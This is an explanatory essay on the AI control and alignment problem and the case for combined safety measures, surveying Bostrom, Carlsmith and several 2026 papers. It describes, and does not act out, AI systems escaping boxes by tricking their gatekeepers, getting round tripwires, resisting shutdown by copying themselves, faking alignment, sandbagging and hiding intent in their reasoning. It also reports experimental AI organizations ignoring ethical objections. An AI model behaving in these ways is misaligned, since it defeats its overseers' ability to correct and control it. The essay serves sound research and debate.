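# The AI control problem: is there a single solution, and why are combined strategies proposed?

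## What "the AI control problem" refers to

The AI control problem is how to ensure that advanced AI systems, including those more capable than their makers, act as intended and stay correctable. It overlaps with the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's aims or behavior match a chosen target, such as its developer's intentions or a set of values. Much of the writing on the control problem concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), defines as AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where there is room to be better.

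People who write about the control problem often say that it has no single solution and needs a mix of technical, ethical and societal measures. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety center, concludes the chapter on solutions by saying that "no single solution will suffice" and that the field needs a layered "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each layer covers the holes in the one before it.

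A language model once produced almost the same sentence, in an experiment reported in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The researchers examined whether people could get useful safety research from a model that only predicts text. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and had it continue with the most probable words. It wrote that, unfortunately, "there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem", then recommended defining the system's goals and drawing up a framework that included ethical considerations. When the researchers changed the heading to make the text look like a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model announced a full solution and promised principles and strategies, but gave none.

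Hubinger and colleagues interpret the first continuation as a prediction about documents. A paper with that title, written at that time, would probably discuss what a solution might involve without containing one. They are cautious about this interpretation because OpenAI had also trained the model on human feedback. Under any interpretation, neither output is evidence about alignment. People and models can both easily produce the sentence, and anyone who relies on it needs to explain why no single method, however much improved, could solve the problem.

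### Wiener's warning

Concern about controlling machines predates the phrase "AI control problem". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that machines can produce only what people put into them and must therefore always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat its programmer using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

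Wiener's argument requires only that the machine be faster than people, not cleverer. People may be able, in principle, to understand everything a machine does, but understand it too late to matter. They also need information to know when to stop it. Wiener compares an operator without this information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. The owner of an automated bottle factory set to maximize output might go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the game's rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

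Wiener concluded from such cases that if people cannot effectively interrupt a machine once it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want, and not just something that resembles it. If they can step in quickly enough, some error in the purpose is tolerable. Wiener was not hopeful that they could. He thought that people want from machines what slaveholders wanted from slaves, both intelligence and obedience, and that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

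### Bostrom's eight methods

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, titled the ninth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "The Control Problem". He based the chapter on the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one person (the principal) hires another (the agent), who has interests of their own and knows things the principal does not. For example, if you pay someone to find you a house, you can't easily check how many houses they looked at.

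An AI project contains two problems of this kind, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary of the chapter for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics. First, the sponsors need the engineers to serve the sponsors' interests. The difficulties here are familiar, and so are the remedies, such as oversight and paying managers in company stock. Second, the engineers need the AI to pursue the goals they intend, and to keep doing so once it passes some threshold of intelligence and competence. Bostrom uses the name "control problem" only for the second problem, between developer and AI, which he considers unlike any agency problem people have faced.

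The economist Robin Hanson has used the comparison to question a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe by the researcher Paul Christiano. According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Hanson argued that the scenario would require extremely high "agency rents", the economic term for what a principal loses to an agent's divergent interests, and that the economic literature is strong evidence against rents of that size. The strength of his argument depends on whether findings about people who hire people also apply to agents much more capable than their principals, which Bostrom denies.

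Bostrom thinks that testing an AI and watching its behavior is not enough, because it might behave well only while it is weak or being watched. Researchers now use the term "deceptive alignment" for an AI that appears to share its trainers' aims while holding others. Bostrom therefore looks to two families of methods: capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were already using similar terms. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, which is about confined systems that only answer questions, lists "capability control" and "motivational control" among its keywords and covers extra layers of precaution on top of the confinement.

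The simplest form of capability control is boxing, which isolates the AI from the outside world. Engineers can do this physically by giving it no robot arms or network connection, and perhaps by putting it in a Faraday cage, since a computer can generate radio waves by moving electrons in its processors. They can also restrict the flow of information, in the extreme case by letting the AI answer only "yes" or "no" through a teletype. But a clever system might trick the person who asks the questions and reads the answers into letting it out. Tight restrictions also make the AI less useful, which some sponsors will not accept.

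Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that cooperating serves its goals. In Bostrom's most interesting version, the AI's one final goal is to collect secret strings of numbers ("cryptographic reward tokens") that its operators hold and can destroy. The first token gives the AI 99% of the maximum utility it can ever have, the second gives 99% of the remainder, and so on. The next token is therefore always worth 99 times as much to the AI as all later tokens combined.

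Bostrom supposes that the AI has at least a 2% chance of losing the next token if it defects, and less than a 1% chance if it cooperates. Defecting then lowers its chance of getting that token by more than one percentage point, an expected loss of more than 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 of the remaining utility. A long-range scheme could secure at most the 0.01 in the later tokens, and a cooperating AI can expect nearly all of that anyway if the operators keep providing tokens. A utility maximizer would therefore cooperate.

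The AI may come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or worry that they will blunder, fall ill or lose power, and it may take precautions that are dangerous for everyone else. Bostrom also doubts that the operators could tell whether what the AI does for them really benefits them.

Stunting means limiting the system to slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of data. The system may overcome these limits if they are too weak, but making them too strict leaves the engineers with ordinary dumb software. It is also hard to know what data is narrow enough, because a superintelligent system might infer a good deal about other subjects from facts about peptide chemistry alone.

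Tripwires are tests that shut the project down if they find signs of danger in the AI. Detectors can check for attempts to escape confinement, regular exams can check for new or fast-growing abilities, and monitors can check the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final values. Bostrom thinks tripwires are useful during development when combined with other methods. However, the AI might find a way around them, and developers may lose patience with them if they keep going off.

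The most obvious form of motivation selection is direct specification, in which programmers write the right rules or values into the AI. The usual example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), explains how the first law goes wrong. It forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Humans come to harm all the time, so a powerful robot might decide that the safest thing is to put everyone into an artificial coma. The programmers could define "harm" to rule out this solution, but that wouldn't close other loopholes. Drawing on work by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, Danaher also argues more generally that every known moral rule leads to something terrible in some cases. People recoil in those cases because of shared intuitions, which an AI may not have.

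However, *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that such stories only show what happens when a few people spend a little time on the task. A thousand researchers with a decade might write a much better specification. Whether it would be good enough depends on whether a very slightly wrong specification is nearly as good as the right one or nearly worthless, which is disputed.

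Domesticity is a less demanding approach, in which the designers give the AI goals that keep it to a small sphere of action, so that they don't have to specify how it should behave in the world at large. The usual example is an oracle, which wants only to answer questions correctly. Even that goal has a problem, because an AI could always use more computing resources to make sure of its answers. The AI's idea of a minimal impact also has to match ours.

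With indirect normativity, the designers give the AI a procedure for finding values instead of the values themselves. The AI works out what people would have wanted if they had thought about it long and hard. This leaves the difficult intellectual work to the system best able to do it, but all the risk then lies in the choice of procedure, where a slight mistake could be devastating.

Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, most obviously a human one, and makes it more intelligent. The process might magnify the person's flaws or corrupt a good character. Augmentation is not an option if the first superintelligence is a machine that engineers build from scratch.

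Bostrom treats capability control as a temporary measure. He wants control methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterward it may be strong enough to defeat any attempt to constrain it. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers, his twelfth chapter starts from the premise that people cannot restrain a superintelligence forever, so it will have to acquire values they can live with. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* add that competition makes restraint harder to sustain. Boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence and don't let anyone use it fully, so a careful developer's AI falls behind once someone less careful builds an unrestrained one. The notes acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might be almost as useful, or might at least help people reach a more stable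 situation.

The founding text of the field already combines methods. Bostrom ends the chapter by asking which set of methods best suits the situation, and he suggests pairings, such as a domestic AI inside a physical box, which would be unable to leave and would also not want to. This is weaker than the common claim that there is no single solution. Bostrom treats capability control as a way to gain time for motivation selection, and his taxonomy does not rule out that one method of motivation selection could someday be enough.

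### Two problems, or one under two names

Some early readers did not think the problem was hard. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought given to ways of cutting off an AI's electricity by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expected that engineers would simply reprogram an AI if they regretted its decisions.

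In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) give the standard reasons why switching off an AI might not work. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. It might copy itself across the internet, which would leave no central switch. Power grids and financial markets might depend on it so heavily that turning it off would do enormous damage. Or it might hide what it can do until it is too late. Druzin and colleagues present these as possibilities, not predictions, and argue that nobody can guarantee that switching off an AI will work.

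They also complain about terminology. Many writers use "control problem" and "alignment problem" for the same thing, and Druzin and colleagues want to keep them apart. In their usage the control problem is how to maintain control over an intelligence superior to our own, and the alignment problem is how to make AI act in line with the goals that people intend. Since people could solve either problem without the other, there are four possible outcomes:

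| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **In control** | A powerful AI promotes human flourishing, and people can control it. | The AI sometimes acts against human interests, but people can step in and change its behavior. |
| **Loss of control** | People can no longer control the AI, but it improves human welfare. | The AI acts against human interests, and nobody can stop it. |

In their view, only the lower-right outcome is catastrophic. Of the two mixed outcomes, they prefer the lower-left, an aligned AI that nobody controls, even though humanity would have given up much of its agency. They describe alignment as a failsafe in case control fails.

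That ranking is debatable. In the lower-left cell, people cannot correct a mistake about what "aligned" should have meant if they discover it later. In the upper-right cell, correction helps only if people notice the harm in time, which is the difficulty Wiener raised. The two problems are also less separate than the grid suggests. Druzin and colleagues themselves trace the loss of control partly to a badly defined goal, and Bostrom counted shaping an AI's motives as one way to control it. Still, on the grid's own terms, solving either problem is enough to avert catastrophe. The reason to work on both is that nobody can be certain of solving either, and a sufficiently reliable method would remove that uncertainty.

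The economist Anton Korinek divides the AI control problem differently, into direct control and social control, in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, written soon after Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. Direct control means that the system does what its operator wants. Amazon lacked it when its résumé-screening system was biased against women, and Microsoft lacked it when its chatbot posted inflammatory tweets. The creators presumably regretted these AI decisions, but changing the systems afterward did not undo them. Mark Zuckerberg lacked direct control in March 2021, when he launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines and his own platform filled with misinformation about them.

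Social control means that what the operator wants is acceptable to everyone else. Problems of social control can arise even when a system works very well. Facebook's recommendation model, which predicted which posts people would engage with, was highly effective at increasing engagement. According to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company knew from internal research that Instagram use was associated with serious increases in body-image problems among teenage girls, and did not adequately address them. Better direct control would not have helped those teenagers, because it would have given the company more of the engagement it already wanted.

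A year later, Korinek and Balwit (2022) made the same division in *Aligned with Whom?* but called the two parts direct and social *alignment*, which shows how loosely "control" and "alignment" are used interchangeably. In their account, the direct problem calls for more robust implementation through better engineering. The social problem comes from conflicts between individual and group goals, so it calls for governance, which means enforcing existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI and designing new norms that apply to the systems themselves.

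Bostrom's two agency problems are between sponsors and engineers, and between engineers and their AI. A project could solve both and still harm everyone outside it. If the control problem includes Korinek's social problem, a purely technical single solution is impossible almost by definition, because no method for making an AI obey its operator can make the operator's wishes acceptable. Under Bostrom's usage, whether such a solution exists is still an open question. Much of the disagreement about single solutions may arise because people are trying to solve different problems.

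"AI control" also has a narrow, recent meaning that goes back to the research group Redwood Research. It refers to safeguards meant to make a model unable to cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned.

### What would count as solving it

Carlsmith gives a careful definition of "solving" the alignment problem, based on two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. They resist shutdown, mislead their overseers or gather resources without permission, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means that some humans have access to the main benefits superintelligent AI could provide, such as cures for diseases. People fail on the alignment problem if they fail on Safety, and they solve it if they achieve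 both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and become able to draw out the agents' main useful capabilities safely.

Carlsmith describes two outcomes between failing to solve the problem and solving it. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, an option he wants to keep available. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive surroundings. In either case, people could still get the benefits another way, for instance from AI that is only somewhat better than people. He calls safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

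The definition does not mention methods. Carlsmith deliberately leaves open how much of the safety comes from an AI's motives and how much from limits on its options, so either a single technique or a combination of partial measures would count as a solution if it worked.

Carlsmith's definition is also modest. Solving the problem in his sense does not mean that people can safely build the most powerful AI possible, or that they will be safe forever or even for the first few decades. It does not require an AI to share human values completely. It also does not ensure that careful developers can keep pace with reckless ones, which would require a very low safety tax (the extra cost or lost performance that comes with making a system safe). One company could solve the problem while a rogue AI from another company is already loose. Carlsmith says that a solution in his sense is very far from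 enough on its own.

A single technical method looks less adequate under a stricter standard for what counts as a "solution". A technique can make an AI safe only if its developer uses it. If a solution has to protect the world for decades, something other than the technique has to deal with developers who skip the precautions.

Even by the modest standard, nobody has a solution. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith sketches how people might shape the motives of an advanced AI in four steps. First, they make sure that it follows instructions in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue. Second, they make sure that it is not faking this good behavior. Third, they study how its behavior carries over to dangerous situations, which they cannot test directly without risking disaster. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out rogue behavior. Carlsmith does not call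 this a solution, by which he would mean a detailed, feasible plan that will work with high confidence, and he is not sure that it even counts as a plan. The steps also depend on one another, so they do not back one another up the way layered safeguards are supposed to. If the AI is faking, for example, what people learn from the safe situations may be worthless as a basis for the third step.

One position in the dispute is that safety should rest on a single method dependable enough that nothing else has to catch its mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about what people want is a serious candidate. This is hard to achieve because the method has to work in dangerous situations where nobody could test it beforehand. The other position is that people should not count on finding such a method and should combine many fallible measures, which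 engineers call defense in depth. This protects only to the extent that the measures do not all fail under the same conditions. Some people reject the question itself. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares the search for a solution to expecting a single paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability".

Others have begun to think that current methods are nearly sufficient. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer disagrees, arguing that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

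## Three arguments that there is no single problem to solve

Asking whether alignment is solved, nearly solved or far from solved makes sense only if there is one thing to solve. Three papers from 2026 argue that there isn't, for quite different reasons. Some of these reasons would rule out a single solution, while others would only make one less valuable.

### The "Manhattan project" framing

People who worry that autonomous AI agents might take control of human affairs often say that someone has to "solve the alignment problem" first. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Friederich and Dung argue that people who say this often think of the task as being like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. It had a definite goal, it was mostly a job for scientists and engineers, and everyone could tell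 when it had succeeded.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a good example. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. Top researchers, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

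Friederich and Dung identify five assumptions in this framing and argue that each "may not actually be true". That is a cautious claim, and some of the assumptions are much more doubtful than others.

Developers measure alignment by degree, not as a *binary* property that a system either has or lacks. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, describes the company's best overall measure. One AI agent puts the model into a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Anthropic's September 2025 model did much better than its May models, and the November model did better again. But a matter of degree can still have a threshold that counts, just as bridges vary in strength but each either holds a given truck or collapses. The harder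 problem is that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a superintelligent system.

A *natural kind* is a category that exists regardless of how people sort things. Gold is the usual example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons. If alignment is not a natural kind, the systems that people call "aligned" may share no underlying property that a single technique could produce. Alignment could still be achievable. Airworthiness isn't a natural kind either, but engineers build airworthy planes by meeting a long list of separate requirements, which looks more like a combined strategy than a single solution.

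The assumption that alignment is *mainly technical-scientific* is probably the weakest of the five. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read and scored 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Most never define values and rely instead on "preferences", which can reduce a complicated, culturally specific idea to a choice between two outputs. Dung's manuscript *Values in science and AI alignment research* argues that even the empirical part of the field is strongly value-laden and that its researchers handle this badly.

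*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that it is too simple to divide alignment, as a common compromise does, into a technical problem (how to encode values) and a normative one (which values to encode). Both problems concern the system's objectives, but things can also go wrong because of what the parties know or whom the system acts for. Neither better engineering nor moral agreement would remove these other failures.

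People who work on alignment disagree about whether it is *realistically achievable*. Leike thinks it increasingly looks solvable, partly because simple interventions have worked so well. After his team added some targeted training data, one family of bad behavior in agents fell to about zero in the team's tests. He wrote this before OpenAI agents took part in a real hacking incident later in 2026. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what current models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, similarly claims that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that the problem is unsolved.

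Finally, to *operationalize* alignment means turning it into something people can measure. Developers can do this for current models, with difficulty. Leike calls the auditing method "very imperfect", and one known weakness is that a model may recognize a test and behave better because of it. His team found a set of training data that caused much of this awareness in one model. After they removed the data, the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Measurement is weakest for systems whose actions people can't understand, which are also the systems that people most need to measure. Leike compares the work on these systems to raising a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

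Friederich and Dung also claim that framing alignment as a problem to be solved may push public debate and decisions toward faster development and deployment than is responsible. If alignment is seen as a project with an end date, a company can announce that it has finished, and nobody has to plan for partial success. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also treats alignment as a problem to be solved, and it concludes that development should stop until somebody solves it. The bias toward haste seems most likely when the people who get to declare the problem solved also want to deploy.

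### Three ideals under one word

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, makes a more specific case against treating alignment as one thing. "Aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and to what. The paper identifies three common answers in the research literature.

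- **Task reliability.** An AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Researchers compare measurable behavior with the developer's intentions. A chatbot that invents a legal citation is misaligned in this sense, whatever its motives.
- **Social judiciousness.** An AI is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people actually use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Here the standard comes from outside the company. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks exactly as its designers intended, and gets its users addicted, is perfectly reliable and still misaligned.
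- **Takeover avoidance.** An AI is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. The concern is what a future system much more capable than people would be trying to bring about, and whether it would hide this until nobody could stop it.

Their main example of a conflict is the effort to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. A researcher who cares about social judiciousness has good reason to want fewer of them, because models repeat misinformation from their training data and people believe it. A researcher who cares about takeover avoidance may be uneasy about the same work, because it makes the model more competent. A model with a more accurate picture of the world may also know more about its own situation, including whether someone is testing it. If it has bad aims, that knowledge could help it deceive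 its overseers or "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on a test). This researcher would want specific countermeasures to accompany the improvement.

One of the two researchers worries about harm from incompetent systems, and the other worries about harm from competent systems with the wrong aims.

Task reliability can conflict with the other ideals too. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of factual questions about people. Jha and colleagues give this as a case where a model may get better at things its developer wants, such as mathematics, but worse at avoiding things the developer doesn't want. A developer may also train a model to write out reasoning that never looks objectionable. This improves the visible text, but the model may simply learn to hide what it intends.

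One objection is that such conflicts are rare, and that in practice work on one ideal usually helps the others. Jha and colleagues call this "good enough" convergence, and they agree that some projects help everyone, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data and having outsiders evaluate models. But they don't think even evaluations are a safe example, because evaluations vary so much in method and subject. A regulator who asks only for an "alignment audit" might get a test of whether the model can copy itself when the real concern was racial bias, or the reverse. They say that anyone who believes in broad convergence should argue for it, and that they have not found such an argument in the literature.

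This reply shows only that one audit can't do every job, which is less than Jha and colleagues want to establish. A regulator can commission two audits, and then the only conflict is over time and money. Jha and colleagues also leave the size of the tradeoffs open. They propose that someone measure how quickly work against hallucination increases the abilities a model would need for scheming. If it hardly increases them, their best example becomes much less interesting.

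They also compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of the same object. This seems wrong, because a model that states facts accurately could also do society no harm and have no interest in taking over. The conflicts they describe arise between the research projects that pursue these ideals. Similarly, a drug for high blood pressure may damage the kidneys, yet plenty of people have healthy blood pressure and healthy kidneys.

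Anyone who claims to have a solution still has to say which ideal it is for. A method that made models perfectly reliable at their tasks could leave their social judiciousness unchanged.

### Großmann's chain of claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the most sweeping argument of the three papers. It claims that alignment has no well-defined target, and that even if people specify one, nobody can guarantee in general that an AI will meet it. It adds that even if an AI does meet the target, the result may still be bad for society.

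Großmann first rejects the idea that people could recognize misalignment by its results. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Transformers eventually did severe harm. Judged by results, the AI was misaligned all along, although nobody in 2000 could have known it. Courts avoid such hindsight in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. So people need to fix a target in advance, and Großmann sees three difficulties with that.

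People disagree about what an AI should be aligned with. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* describes problems with the main candidates. An AI that follows each user's wishes will help malicious users. One that serves shareholders will chase profit at other people's expense, and one that serves the majority may oppress minorities. An AI's developers are a small, unrepresentative group. If the AI is supposed to discover objective morality, nobody can check its answer. Großmann notes that even the narrower task of removing bias from a model requires contested judgments. In one well-known method, the researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so somebody had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

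Once people have chosen a target, it is also hard to know which actions will serve it. In Großmann's example, an AI helps a drug company optimize how a protein binds to another molecule, which looks harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. Whether the AI should have helped depended on a fact that may not have existed at the time.

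Values also change. Many views about gender or acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago are no longer acceptable. AI may cause some of this change, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Someone who talks to AI systems every day may gradually become more comfortable with letting them decide things. In the worst case, a system could meet its target by changing people until they want what it already does.

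One response, proposed by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which people could accept even where they disagree about morality. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct value system, but objects that it only moves the problem, because somebody then has to define a fair process.

That is true, but moving a problem can largely solve it. People who disagree bitterly about a policy will often accept the result of a vote on it, and large societies could hardly function otherwise. Großmann also concedes that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. His first claim is therefore a strong objection to a system meant to embody human values in general, but a much weaker one to a system meant to follow instructions and accept correction.

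### Rare failures at scale

Großmann bases his second claim partly on theorems about how hard it is to verify complex systems, which also bear on proposals for provably safe AI. His simpler argument is that even a very low failure rate produces many failures if people use a system often enough.

If a model fails once in every million uses, which would be excellent by current standards, and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. To reduce this to one failure a year, the developer would need a failure rate of one in 365 billion. Testing could hardly confirm such a rate, because a tester would need about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

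How much this matters depends on the harm a failure causes. A thousand bad restaurant recommendations a day are tolerable. But if one failure in a million leads to an irreversible disaster, a thousand failures a day, or 365,000 a year, would cause an expected 0.365 disasters a year, with about a 31% chance of at least one. A second safeguard that catches 999 out of every 1,000 failures would cut uncaught failures to one a day and the yearly chance of disaster to about 0.04%.

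The argument supports combining measures only if the second safeguard's mistakes are independent of the first one's. Copies of a single model don't meet this condition. They have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so an unusual situation that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail at the same time. Großmann adds that things could get worse after a failure, because an AI that can copy itself can spread the fault, and competition may favor systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

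This shows how reliable a single method would have to be, and why "nearly always" is a poor standard for a system used a billion times a day. It doesn't rule out a method that reliable.

### When aligned agents form a misaligned group

Großmann's third claim is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not automatically an aligned group. His main experimental evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Shen, Zhu and colleagues. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* compares a single agent with an "AI Organization", in which several copies of the same model, each with a different role, communicate and work toward a common goal. Both used the same model and did the same job, so any difference had to come from the setup.

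The researchers used 12 tasks in which business success and ethics conflict. In ten of them, the AI worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client who wanted, for example, to increase a regional bank's profits or cut a company's workforce. The researchers based these scenarios on real enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. The bank scenario comes from the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid more than $300 million to settle allegations that it had pursued higher profits through discriminatory lending. Another model graded each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave.

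The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 articles from a collection of news stories and get as many views as possible. The fake stories in the collection tended to attract more views. The other program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than the single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. To check that the grading model wasn't just rewarding cautious language, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 for ethics and the organizations' proposals 0.38. Single agents also refused more tasks, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but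 about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent split up the job, and agents that only had to search the web or project the finances tended not to think about ethics at all. A single agent working alone saw the whole plan and always considered ethics. Second, agents that did raise concerns often failed to change what the others did. In the consultancy, others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation strategy that maximized misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm of its own.

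The results with other models are less clear. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did. The two OpenAI models in the study had no general gap, and one of them, GPT-4.1, had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a group.

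A better individual model almost eliminated the problem in two of three settings. That is hard to reconcile with a general law that alignment doesn't compose. It fits Shen and colleagues' more careful conclusion that developers can't assume alignment composes and have to test groups of models separately.

Großmann admits that this study and the similar ones he cites use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. An agent that stops emailing a colleague because the colleague raised an ethical objection is not a very good example of an aligned agent. The group's apparent failure may come from faults in the individual agents that appear only when they interact.

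Part of the claim doesn't depend on individual agents having faults, though. An agent that only looks up prices cannot object to a fraudulent plan it never sees, however good its motives. The remedy is to change how the group divides its work and passes on information, since more training for that agent won't fix the problem. Großmann expects the same difficulty to recur when whole groups of agents deal with people, companies and governments.

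### Gradual disempowerment

At that higher level, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the world without any AI rebelling.

They begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people's work, which gives people influence that is easy to overlook because it has always been there. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and most of it is paid for with income from work. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse orders.

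If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost all of these roles, that influence disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of oil-funded states, which already depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

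The obvious remedies can make things worse. If the government redistributes the profits from AI, people will have money, but they will depend on the government for it and lose the leverage they had over it as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of alignment from the economy to the state.

Throughout this process, each AI system may do exactly what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". They also say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, keeping AI from accumulating too much influence, strengthening human control over key institutions, and finding ways to align whole societal systems.

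*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for presupposing uninterrupted progress in AI. Other critics, whose view Großmann discusses, think of AI as a normal technology whose effects will continue to depend on people and institutions. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues assumes that AI will become a better substitute for people in most roles. That assumption is not far-fetched, though, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

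If the scenario is right, whether alignment helps depends on what the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with its designer's intentions will help the designer's company replace its workers. An AI that served what people want on reflection might warn them about where things were heading, or refuse to take part. So the narrower, more achievable kind of alignment would not solve the problem. The broader kind might, but it has all the difficulties with plural and changing values.

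### A solution or an ongoing process

Großmann recommends thinking of alignment instead as an ongoing process between people and AI systems, with no final solution. In practice, this would mean continuously monitoring effects on society instead of certifying a model once, and repeatedly deciding which uses to restrict. For instance, if AI agents began to flood a public agency with comments or applications, developers and the agency would work out a response together. He also wants the people who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable for what the agents do.

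*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes the same point by comparing alignment to raising children and managing an economy. No parent ever "solves" child-rearing, and a twelve-year-old who seems well behaved may be hiding what they do online. Central banks intervene all the time, yet no country has become immune to recessions. AI would be harder still, because people may lack the advantage in knowledge and power that a parent has over a ten-year-old.

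However, something that needs constant maintenance can still be a solution. Clean water is a solution to cholera, even though engineers have to maintain a city's water system forever. The comparisons do rule out a solution that people could install once and then forget.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post has a cleverer reply, suggesting that somebody with an automated system that was generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating could say they had the solution to those things. An AI that kept itself and its successors aligned as the world changed would be a single solution to a problem that never ends.

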